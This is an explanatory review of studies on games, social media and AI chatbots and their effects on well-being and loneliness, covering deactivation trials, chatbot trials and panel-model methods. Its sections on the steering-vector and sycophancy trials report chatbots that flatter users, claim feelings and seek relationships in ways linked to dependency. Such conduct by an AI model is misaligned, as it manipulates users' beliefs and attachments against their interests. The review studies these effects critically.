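Ballou and colleagues surveyed 703 American adults and obtained records of their play on Nintendo's Switch console over periods of up to a year. Again they found no link between hours played and well-being. But for general mental well-being, the plausible effect of an extra hour ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, and the upper end is three times the threshold. They rightly call their result inconclusive. Over half the participants had not played a Nintendo-published game in the two weeks before the survey, and the records left out other companies' games, which made up 37% of participants' time on the console.

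In both of these later studies, people's well-being was more closely related to their attitude to playing than to how many hours they played. Players in the seven-game study whose enjoyment and interest rose by one point on a seven-point scale were later 0.18 points more satisfied with life. In the Nintendo study, people who thought gaming supported their work, relationships and daily routines had better well-being, though feeling well may also make people view their hobbies more favorably.

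### Trials in which people left Facebook

Researchers did not assign anyone in these panels to use a product more or less. In a *deactivation experiment*, they randomly choose which existing users stop using it.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their well-being improved and their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than the comparison group and put a lower value on it. Their earlier valuations may therefore have overstated what Facebook was worth to them, and a company that treats continued use as proof of benefit could make the same mistake.

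A later, much larger pair of experiments ran before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024) reports the political results for 19,857 participants on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. Northeastern Global News explains that having everyone deactivate briefly helped separate the effect of staying away from that of the deactivation process itself.

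Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, combined answers about happiness, depression and anxiety into one score. Six weeks away from Facebook improved that score by 0.060 standard deviations compared with one week away, and six weeks away from Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the middle of the population to just above 52% of it. If the comparison group was still benefiting from its week off at the end, the full effect of leaving is somewhat larger.

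These are the best available estimates of how leaving social media affects the average adult user's mood, but they cover a narrow case. Both experiments took place just before an American election, when people's feeds were presumably full of politics, and leaving might help less when there is less political news. Participants also left while most of their friends stayed, so the results do not show what would happen if a whole school or town gave up Instagram together. Six weeks is also short compared with the years a teenager spends growing up with Instagram.

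### Can a small average hide large effects?

Researchers mostly agree that the average effects are small, but they disagree about whether that is reassuring. An average gain of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook could mean that everyone gains 0.06, or that one person in ten gains 0.6 and the rest gain nothing. A gain of 0.6 would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 73% of it, and a product that affected a tenth of its users that much would be a serious public health problem.

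A randomised trial does not easily tell these cases apart, since nobody can observe the same person both on and off Facebook in the same six weeks. Comparing the spread of scores between those who left and those who stayed might not help, even with thousands of people in each arm. If one in ten of those who left gained 0.6, and they had started out no happier or sadder than the rest, the standard deviation in their group would grow by less than 2%.

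The argument for taking the averages at face value is that researchers have seldom found large effects where they have looked. Orben and colleagues found no statistically significant effect in more than half of their best analyses, and the effects among girls were still below 0.1 standard deviations. However, in the 2020 experiments, the benefit of leaving Facebook seemed to come from users over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram from women under 25. These analyses were exploratory, and the Facebook result suggests that the benefit was not concentrated among the young people the public worries about most.

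Dividing people by age and sex is a crude way to find those at risk. A shy girl with few friends and a popular one may use Instagram for different purposes, and any opposite effects on them would cancel out in an average for girls. The HomeNet team's work gave an early example, with opposite effects on introverts and extraverts. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* looked for vulnerable ages instead, using surveys of 72,287 people in the UK aged 10 to 80, each questioned up to seven times between 2011 and 2018. An average over all teenagers would dilute any harm that occurs only during a year or two of adolescence.

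*Person-specific* studies estimate a separate effect for each participant, so they can address what parents care about, whether social media is bad for their own child. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* followed individual teenagers over many points in time and found that the effect varied between them. This variation could explain why earlier studies produced a mixture of small positive, small negative and null results.

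The weakness of person-specific studies is that estimates for single people are noisy. If social media had no effect on anyone and each teenager answered 30 surveys, about 15% of teenagers would still show a correlation of −0.2 or lower between their use and their well-being by chance, and another 15% would show a correlation of +0.2 or higher. A careless analyst would conclude that social media harms some teenagers and helps others. Researchers therefore have to show that their estimates vary more than chance would produce, and ideally that the same teenagers show the same pattern when followed again. Better still, they could ask each participant to give up social media in some randomly chosen weeks, though that would only detect effects that come and go within a week.

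The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that social media makes most young people much unhappier, at least over the periods studied, but it doesn't rule out substantial harm to a minority. To detect such harm, a study needs to first record what might make participants vulnerable, such as loneliness or earlier depression, and include enough vulnerable people to estimate the effect on them.

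### From earlier technologies to AI assistants

The HomeNet study lost its control group within six months because people could get the internet for themselves. A chatbot is far easier to get than a home internet connection was in 1998, so long trials that ask people to do without AI will probably lose their control groups too. Asking current users to stop for a few weeks, or assigning them different versions of a product, looks more practical.

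The fading of the first HomeNet results also shows that an early harm found among new users of a new product may not last. AI products change much faster than the internet did between 1995 and 1998.

Other lessons need adjusting for AI. Email was of limited use to people whose friends and relatives were not online, which may explain why low-income users in HomeNetToo got so little social benefit. An AI assistant, however, can help someone whose friends don't use one. Other people's use of AI may still affect that person, for example through competition at work or teachers who come to expect polished essays.

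Researchers will probably learn even less from hours of use when studying an assistant than when studying a game. Two people who each play *Animal Crossing* for an hour do much the same thing, but with an assistant, one might spend the hour on a tax return and the other on a divorce. Researchers will want to record what people use the assistant for, though that may not be enough. Kiesler and colleagues asked about four purposes of internet use, and including them made no significant difference to the overall effects.

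The biggest difference between AI assistants and these earlier technologies is how they adapt to each user. Social media feeds adapt too, but an assistant responds to what a person has just told it, and sometimes to what they told it months ago. A lonely user and a contented one may therefore have very different experiences of the same product, which gives researchers more reason to expect effects to vary between people and less reason to rely on the average. Adaptation also makes it harder to tell cause from effect. If an assistant becomes warmer when people sound unhappy, warm answers will be correlated with unhappiness even if they reduce it. Researchers can address this by randomly assigning how warm the assistant is, and by recording its answers as well as the time people spend with it.

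A technology can have small effects on mood and larger effects on other outcomes. In the HomeNet team's panel of computer and television buyers, the largest change associated with internet use was in self-reported computer skills. It was 0.31 standard deviations, more than twice the change in positive feelings. People use assistants for homework, job applications and medical questions, so a panel that measured only how they felt could miss most of the good or harm that an assistant does them.

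## Randomised trials that assign or withdraw AI

The Facebook experiments took the product away from people who already used it. One team has done the same with AI assistants, but most chatbot trials give people a chatbot and randomise how it behaves. Both designs can show causal effects, but they measure different ones, so a company that confused them could draw the wrong conclusion about its users.

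### What chance protects

Let $Y_i(1)$ be how lonely person $i$ would be at the end of a trial if researchers assigned them a chatbot, and $Y_i(0)$ how lonely they would be otherwise. The chatbot's effect on that person is $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$, but nobody can observe both. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, though, the people who get it are a random sample of everyone in the trial, and so are the people who don't. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore estimates the average effect:

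$$\bar{Y}_{\text{chatbot}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{no chatbot}}\approx \text{average of }\,[\,Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\,]$$

The randomised comparison is only valid if the analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who ignored their instructions. Under this rule, known as *intention to treat*, someone who agreed to give up ChatGPT but used it on the third day still counts as a member of the group assigned to give it up. Excluding such people would leave those who found ChatGPT easiest to do without, and the researchers would then be comparing them with a group that had not been filtered in the same way.

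Random assignment also gives no protection to comparisons based on what participants choose for themselves, such as how long they chat.

### Nine versions of a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known trials, followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The trial measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

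The conditions had no statistically significant effect on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed between conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. Participants who trusted the chatbot more and found it more appealing company were also more dependent on it.

Only the null result comes from random assignment. The link between heavier use and loneliness may mean that long conversations make people lonelier, that lonelier people have longer conversations, or that something else, such as a break-up halfway through the month, caused both. To find out, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example by capping some participants at ten minutes a day.

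The null result doesn't rule out small differences between conditions. If the 981 people split evenly, each mode had about 327, and a comparison of two modes had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations. For a comparison of two of the nine individual conditions, the detectable difference rises to about 0.38. Adjusting for people's starting scores would make smaller differences detectable, but the trial could still easily have missed a difference of 0.1. It also had no group without a chatbot, so if all nine versions had made people equally lonely, it would have found no effect. It matters which version of the paper is cited, because the first, from March 2025, reported effects of the assigned conditions that the revised version does not. Both versions link heavier use to worse outcomes.

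### A graded dose of friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested part of Kirk and colleagues' earlier argument about social reward hacking. It varied how strongly a chatbot was steered towards forming a relationship with its user, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies, one of which sought a relationship with the user while the other avoided it. The relationship-seeking replies used humour, claimed feelings and experiences, confided in the user or showed interest in them. From these pairs the researchers trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when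 added to the activations:

$$a' = a+\lambda v$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations at one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda=0$ the model behaves as usual. The trial used five doses, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). In a separate test, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence. Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.3.

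Written instructions would have been simpler, but participants can get a chatbot to depart from them. When simulated users asked for a change of style, such as "act more like a tool", models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model, at a somewhat stronger dose than the trial used, shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, the vector also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

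In the trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The main analysis compares everyone on the two positive doses ("relationship-seeking") with everyone on the two negative ones ("relationship-avoiding").

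After their first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking model 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking model fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding model rose by 0.19. People found the two about equally helpful throughout. Developers usually collect preferences after one conversation. A company that chose between these models that way would overestimate how much its users would enjoy the relationship-seeking one a month later.

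Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness (+0.5), and people liked the model less at the strongest dose (+1). Kirk and colleagues suggest that the model's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience at +1 put people off, as an almost-human robot does.

### Liking less and wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may crave the next bet while enjoying gambling less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for an early, mild version of this pattern in their participants.

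They measured liking after every conversation by asking how likeable and engaging the model was. Their main measure of wanting was *separation distress*. Each week they asked people how far they agreed that "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Separation distress averaged 6 points higher, out of 100, with the relationship-seeking model. It rose by about 2 points a week across all doses, and more steeply at the higher ones. People also felt less understood by the model over time, and this feeling declined faster with the relationship-seeking version.

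Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model permanently, so the same question meant something different in week four than in week one. This weakens the evidence that attachment grew gradually, but it does not explain the differences between dose groups, because everyone lost access at the same time.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants would spend extra unpaid time at the end saying goodbye to the model instead of finishing immediately, and 44% did. Their separation distress averaged 66, against 36 for those who finished immediately. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly in how many said goodbye, partly because many people who used the coldest model also did so. But people who had used the relationship-seeking model rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship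 in future about 6 points higher out of 100.

To study individuals, the researchers estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They call the pattern of falling liking and rising wanting a signal of dependency. To express how much more common the relationship-seeking model made it, they used the *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology:

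$$\text{NNH}=\frac{1}{\text{risk}_{\text{exposed}}-\text{risk}_{\text{control}}}$$

The number needed to harm (NNH) was 23, meaning that one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 people given the relationship-seeking model instead of the relationship-avoiding one. This is a rise of about 4.3 percentage points, from roughly 21% to 25%. The NNH was 11 when comparing people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model to people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

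The NNH of 23 is uncertain. Its one-sided p-value of 0.025 implies a plausible range from about 12 to infinity, where infinity means no extra cases. The "harm" is also defined by a pair of slopes, and under the main definition a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness are enough. Average liking fell for the relationship-seeking model and rose for the other, so more users of the relationship-seeking model would land in the dependency cell even if wanting had changed identically in both groups. The NNH of 11 has stronger statistical evidence (p = 0.002) but the same problem of definition, so neither number means that one user in 23, or in 11, becomes addicted.

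The trial found no clear effect on emotional or social health, and its estimates were fairly precise. Kirk and colleagues combined four standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health and another for social health. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better immediately after talking to the relationship-seeking model, but that benefit faded over the month.

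Conversation topic mattered slightly more than the model's friendliness. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who discussed policy. Discussing personal matters with an AI might do some harm, or discussing policy might do some good. To distinguish these explanations, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial, who talked to the model in a single session and answered a survey about a month later. Emotional health in the personal-matters group was much the same as in the single-session group, while the policy group's was slightly better.

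On that evidence, the personal conversations were at worst a missed opportunity. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Although both groups came from the same pool of volunteers and the analysis adjusts for their starting health, people willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may differ in other ways from people who sign up for a single session. The same caution applies to the finding that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation.

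The model's effect on beliefs was larger than its effect on health. People assigned the relationship-seeking version moved 14 points out of 100 towards seeing it as a friend instead of a tool, and 5 points towards believing that AI systems are actually conscious. The shift in belief about consciousness did not appear after a single session.

### Flattery against neutrality

The steering vector made the model both warmer and more flattering. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* isolates flattery more cleanly. Its three-week trial of 1,364 people compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots with each other and with no chatbot.

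All three chatbots ran on the same OpenAI model with the same instructions about tone. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to agree with and support the user. Language models tend to flatter even without such instructions, so the researchers passed each of the neutral chatbot's replies through the model again to remove any praise. For the challenging chatbot, they inserted a hidden exchange in which the user appeared to ask the model to point out flaws in the user's reasoning. Participants did not know which chatbot they had.

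Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) than among people with the neutral chatbot. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), but spent no less time with other people. The researchers think satisfaction was lower because people compared the chatbot with the humans in their lives. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by those humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for people with the sycophantic one.

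These effects were small, even though the researchers chose topics where uncritical support is most likely to matter, with the user considering something unwise such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Of the four preregistered main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice changed significantly. People felt no less understood by others, were no less intellectually humble and did not rate themselves more highly. The finding on social satisfaction came from an exploratory measure, which was also preregistered.

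The trial's results also differ from those of Kirk and colleagues. People felt *more* understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot as the weeks passed, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' steering trial they felt less understood by the model, whatever its dose. The trials used different models, topics and questions, and either trend may depend on those details, so a company can't predict from either trial alone how its users' feelings will change.

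The group without a chatbot is of limited use as a control because its members completed only the first and last surveys, while everyone else also had 12 conversations about their problems and answered regular questions about their relationships. A difference between the two could come from the AI, from three weeks of thinking about one's problems or from the questions. The design also didn't require the control group to avoid other AI, so its members may have used some during the study.

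### Word games, journals and strangers

A fairer comparison gives the control group something else to do for the same amount of time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships.

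With about 90 people in each group, though, the trial would usually fail to detect a difference below about 0.4 standard deviations unless adjusting for starting scores greatly improved precision. Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. They propose that a desire for company leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, which lets it influence their social lives. But people were not randomly assigned to see Replika as more or less humanlike, and the effect on their relationships was self-reported.

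The choice of comparison group can make a disappointing result informative. One trial, whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another student or writing a short daily journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness over time, according to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The journal group made it possible to tell whether texting a student had reduced loneliness or texting Sam had increased it.

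### Two weeks without AI

All these trials gave people a chatbot to talk to, usually about themselves, but most people use AI assistants for other things. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people who mainly use ChatGPT for practical tasks have to stop using it. Robert Kraut, who led the HomeNet study of the 1990s, is a co-author.

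The researchers recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The one-day group was the control group, and it gave up AI for a day rather than not at all for much the same reasons as in the Facebook experiments. If its members had given up nothing, they would have known they were in the control group, and only the people assigned to abstain would have had a reason to quit the study in annoyance.

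A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes those held on a phone, and recorded anyone who sent a message when they shouldn't have. People answered full surveys before, during and at the end of the two weeks, with shorter ones in between. They answered another survey two weeks later.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who gave up AI for 14 days than among people who gave it up for one day. A drop of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to a point where about 54% of people are lonelier. The 14-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. They spent no less time working, but the researchers did not measure how much they got done. Helping people get more done may well be an assistant's main benefit.

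Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This suggests that the difference lasted, but it isn't good evidence that the benefit grew. The plausible ranges, about −0.19 to −0.01 at first and −0.30 to −0.03 later, overlap almost entirely, and some participants had left by the later measurement.

General well-being and emotional state did not change significantly at either point. The researchers had registered separate predictions for loneliness and emotional state, so they did not adjust the loneliness result (p = 0.028) for having tested both. A simple adjustment would raise it to 0.056. They also designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one they found. Trials that detect a smaller effect than they were designed for tend to overestimate it. The result is the best evidence so far on everyday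 use of AI assistants, but it needs replication.

Zhao and colleagues favour the explanation that assistants take over small requests that people used to make of each other. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of using an assistant. But only 7.7% of the 14-day group's written answers mentioned this, while 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. In exploratory analyses, people who were socialising more and enjoying it more after a week were less lonely by the end. That fits the explanation, but people were not randomly assigned to socialise more, and those who already felt less lonely might well have gone out more.

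People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from stopping (p = 0.021), whereas daily time spent on AI made no significant difference (p = 0.965). This may be because an assistant gradually becomes part of someone's routine. But people who signed up early may also have been different from the start. For example, ChatGPT's first users were mostly men.

The finding on daily use helps interpret the correlation between longer use and loneliness in Fang and colleagues. If longer daily use makes people lonelier, we would expect heavy users to gain most from stopping, and they didn't. This evidence is weak because people estimated their own use and mostly used ChatGPT for work, but it gives some reason to suspect that loneliness leads to heavy chatbot use as much as the reverse.

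### Did people comply, and did they say what researchers hoped to hear?

Among those who finished the two weeks, 81% of the 14-day group abstained completely, as did 92% of people asked to abstain for one day. Since the main analysis counts everyone as assigned, the cheats dilute the estimate. If they gained nothing at all from their partial abstinence, the effect on people who fully complied would be roughly

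$$\frac{-0.099}{0.814}\approx-0.12$$

This is probably slightly too large, because someone who first used AI on the tenth day had still gone nine days without it. Either way, imperfect compliance barely changes the conclusion here. It would matter far more in a year-long trial, where most of the people abstaining from AI might have started using it again partway through.

The count of participants who cheated may also be too low. The extension could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but the researchers had to rely on participants to report honestly whether they had used a rival assistant on their phones. Participants in the 14-day group earned an $80 bonus if they complied, compared with $5.71 for a single day, so they had good reason not to report a quick question to Gemini.

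Participants in trials that assign a chatbot can also use other AI systems. A third of those in the four-week steering trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Someone assigned the coldest model could still talk to a warmer one outside the trial. Such trials therefore estimate the effect of giving people a particular chatbot in addition to whatever other AI systems they use.

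*Demand effects*, which occur when participants guess what the researchers expect and behave or answer accordingly, are harder to measure. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) assigned 89 people to use a commercial chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, in ways that could include trying to build a friendship with it. Another 60 carried on as usual. The researchers told the chatbot users that staff could read their conversations, reminded them of their task every week and followed up with those who neglected it. Reported attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points. Some of that increase may be real, but people who are instructed to use a chatbot this way and repeatedly asked whether they feel attached to it can probably guess what the researchers expect.

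Blinding is the best defence against participants guessing what a study is testing. Participants who don't know that others have a less flattering chatbot are unlikely to guess that the study is about flattery. Abstainers, however, always know that they are abstaining. A control group that abstains for only one day is also asked to stop, but its members know that they have returned to normal use. Many people have read that technology makes us lonely, so the two groups may expect different effects.

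Usage records can help check self-reports where blinding is impossible. At the later survey, people in the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. People may have exaggerated, or remembered their good intentions better than their behaviour, but the estimates from the records are too imprecise to contradict the self-reports. No such record exists for loneliness, though researchers could, with permission, count calls and messages to friends.

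### Giving AI and taking it away

The trials answer rather different questions:

| Trial | What chance decided | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and the kind of conversation | One version of a chatbot against another |
| Kirk and colleagues | How strongly the model sought a relationship | A warmer model against a colder one |
| *Sycophantic AI* | How the chatbot responded to the user's views | Flattery against neutrality or challenge |
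| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Starting to use a companion app against another pastime |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI or one | Established users stopping against carrying on |

Zhao and colleagues argue that experiments which introduce people to AI reveal its effects only on new adopters. This is a little too strong, since many participants in the assignment trials had used other chatbots before. Still, only withdrawal trials measure the effects of a product that people have had months to make part of their lives. Newcomers will also become harder to find as AI spreads.

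One might hope to get around this by treating withdrawal as adoption in reverse, so that if giving up AI makes people less lonely, taking it up must have made them lonelier by the same amount. Written out, the two effects are:

$$\text{Adoption}=\text{average of }\,[\,Y(\text{new user, uses AI})-Y(\text{new user, does not})\,]$$

$$\text{Withdrawal}=\text{average of }\,[\,Y(\text{old user, stops})-Y(\text{old user, carries on})\,]$$

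Assigning AI and withdrawing it have equal and opposite effects only if two conditions hold, both of which often fail: new and existing users are alike, and people who stop using AI return at once to where they would have been if they had never started.

A trial that withdraws AI can misjudge the effect of adopting it. A bookkeeper might save an hour a day when she first lets an AI reconcile her accounts. If a trial takes it away two years later, she may need two extra hours a day because she is out of practice. The trial would then make the AI look twice as useful as it was when she adopted it, because the result would include her loss of skill. A withdrawal trial can also understate harm. If some of her friendships have lapsed because she spent two years asking an AI for advice, a fortnight without it won't bring them back, so the trial will miss some of the harm.

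A temporary withdrawal also has effects that never having used AI would not. People may enjoy the novelty of a fortnight off, or put off difficult tasks until they get their assistant back. They can also ask colleagues who still have AI, and those colleagues may use it to answer. People who can't imagine managing without AI don't volunteer. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues screened, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who would have wanted far more money, and they may be the ones whose lives AI has changed most, for better or worse.

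For these reasons the results do not really conflict, even though withdrawal reduced loneliness and none of the larger assignment trials found that a chatbot raised it. Most of those trials compared one chatbot with another, and the word-game trial was too small to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. A company deciding whether to make its assistant less flattering should use evidence from assignment trials, because they test that kind of change. To learn how its assistant affects long-standing users, it needs a withdrawal trial.

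Researchers could also combine the two designs by giving people an assistant and randomly choosing whether to take it away after a month or a year. If withdrawal had a larger effect after a year, they would know that longer use was responsible, which the comparison of old and new ChatGPT accounts cannot establish.

Nobody has yet run a trial like that. None of the randomised comparisons above lasted much longer than a month, so they can't show whether a small rise in loneliness disappears, as it did in HomeNet, or grows over several years.

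These trials also do not establish which groups of users fare worse. The larger effect among holders of older ChatGPT accounts comes from a single trial. In the sycophancy trial, the effects did not differ significantly between people with weak and strong social networks, or between people who initially trusted AI advice more and those who trusted it less. But a trial that can only just detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations across all its participants will usually miss a difference of the same size between two halves of them. The trials therefore do not show whether lonely people are at greater risk from a flattering chatbot than anyone else.

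## Surveys that return to the same AI users

Several teams have followed AI users in observational panels for much longer than any of these trials, some for a year. The main difficulty with these panels is *reverse causation*. If heavy users are lonelier, loneliness may have led them to chatbots rather than resulted from using them. Researchers try to detect this by checking which change came first.

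### Using the order of events

Let $x_{it}$ be how much person $i$ uses a chatbot at wave $t$, and $y_{it}$ how lonely that person is. The usual tool is the *cross-lagged panel model*, which predicts each of the two from both of them at the previous wave. Leaving out the averages for each wave, it is

$$y_{it}=a_y\,y_{i,t-1}+b\,x_{i,t-1}+e_{it}$$

$$x_{it}=a_x\,x_{i,t-1}+c\,y_{i,t-1}+u_{it}$$

The coefficients $a_y$ and $a_x$ measure how much loneliness and chatbot use persist from one wave to the next, and $e_{it}$ and $u_{it}$ capture everything else. Among people who were equally lonely at the last wave, $b$ measures how much lonelier the heavier users are now. Among people who used the chatbot equally at the last wave, $c$ measures how much more the lonelier ones use it now. If both are positive, loneliness and chatbot use may each be increasing the other.

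This is clearly better than a single survey. But two people can give the same answer at one wave and still differ in how lonely they generally are, and that difference alone can bias the model's estimates.

### A vicious circle that isn't there

Suppose a survey follows 400 people whose usual loneliness and chatbot use never change. Half average 6 out of 10 for loneliness and use a chatbot for 60 minutes a day, while the other half average 4 out of 10 and 20 minutes. At each wave, one coin toss puts a person's loneliness a point above or below their usual level, and a separate toss puts their daily use 20 minutes above or below its usual level. The lonelier group therefore uses chatbots more on average, but changes in a person's use are unrelated to changes in their loneliness.

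Now take the 200 people who score exactly 5 for loneliness in January, and survey them again in May:

| Minutes a day in January | People | Who they are | Loneliness in January | Average loneliness in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Usually contented, having a bad month | 5 | 4 |
| 40 | 100 | Half of each | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 50 | Usually lonely, having a good month | 5 | 6 |

Among people who were equally lonely in January, the heaviest users are two points lonelier than the non-users by May, because both groups have returned to their usual levels of loneliness and the heaviest users' usual level is higher. The cross-lagged model, fitted to all 400 people, gives $b=0.33$, so each extra standard deviation of use predicts a third of a standard deviation more loneliness at the next wave. The reverse path, $c$, is also 0.33. A researcher would conclude that chatbot use and loneliness strongly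 reinforce each other, although there is no such feedback in this population.

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, proposed a remedy. They split each score into the average for that wave, the person's lasting distance from that average, and a temporary departure from the person's own usual level:

$$y_{it}=\mu_t+\kappa_i+y^*_{it}\qquad x_{it}=\pi_t+\omega_i+x^*_{it}$$

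The lasting parts, $\kappa_i$ and $\omega_i$, are the *random intercepts*. The cross-lagged equations then apply only to the temporary parts:

$$y^*_{it}=\alpha_y\,y^*_{i,t-1}+\beta\,x^*_{i,t-1}+e_{it}$$

$$x^*_{it}=\alpha_x\,x^*_{i,t-1}+\gamma\,y^*_{i,t-1}+u_{it}$$

Here $\beta$ shows whether someone who uses a chatbot more than they usually do is later lonelier than they usually are. In the example, both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are zero, and the link between chatbot use and loneliness appears only as a correlation between the two random intercepts. Orben and colleagues used this kind of model to study British teenagers.

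A model that separates a person's usual level from passing deviations needs at least three survey waves, because two are too few to tell them apart. Its estimates are also less precise than those of a model that doesn't separate them. If a chatbot made someone lonelier before the study began and they have stayed that way, the model treats the harm as part of their usual level and cannot detect it.

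### Loneliness first, or use first?

The best-known panel on this question covers adults in general, not just enthusiasts. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the 2,149 participants lived in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, and that 979 of them answered all four surveys. In each survey, they reported how often they had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes, such as conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt over the same period. The surveys were four months apart, so each set of answers covered a new period, which makes the order of events clearer than in most panels.

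People who felt more isolated at one wave tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who used chatbots more for social purposes also tended to feel more isolated at the next wave. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Dunn's explanation, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation come and go, whereas people's sense of how connected they are is part of a more stable self-image that a chatbot would hardly change in a few months. That is plausible, but Hedrih reports that social connection tended to be lower four months after a break-up, so the measure can change in that time. Any effect of chatbots is probably smaller than that difference.

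Lasting differences between people can also produce such a pattern if the model does not remove them. Suppose the swings in loneliness in the example of 400 people were 0.3 points instead of a whole point, as they might be on a steadier questionnaire. The ordinary cross-lagged model would give 0.10 for use predicting loneliness but 0.63 for loneliness predicting use, even though neither affects the other. With the larger swings of a single noisy question, it would show links in both directions. Random intercepts remove this artefact, so anyone relying on a two-way result should check that the analysis included them. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

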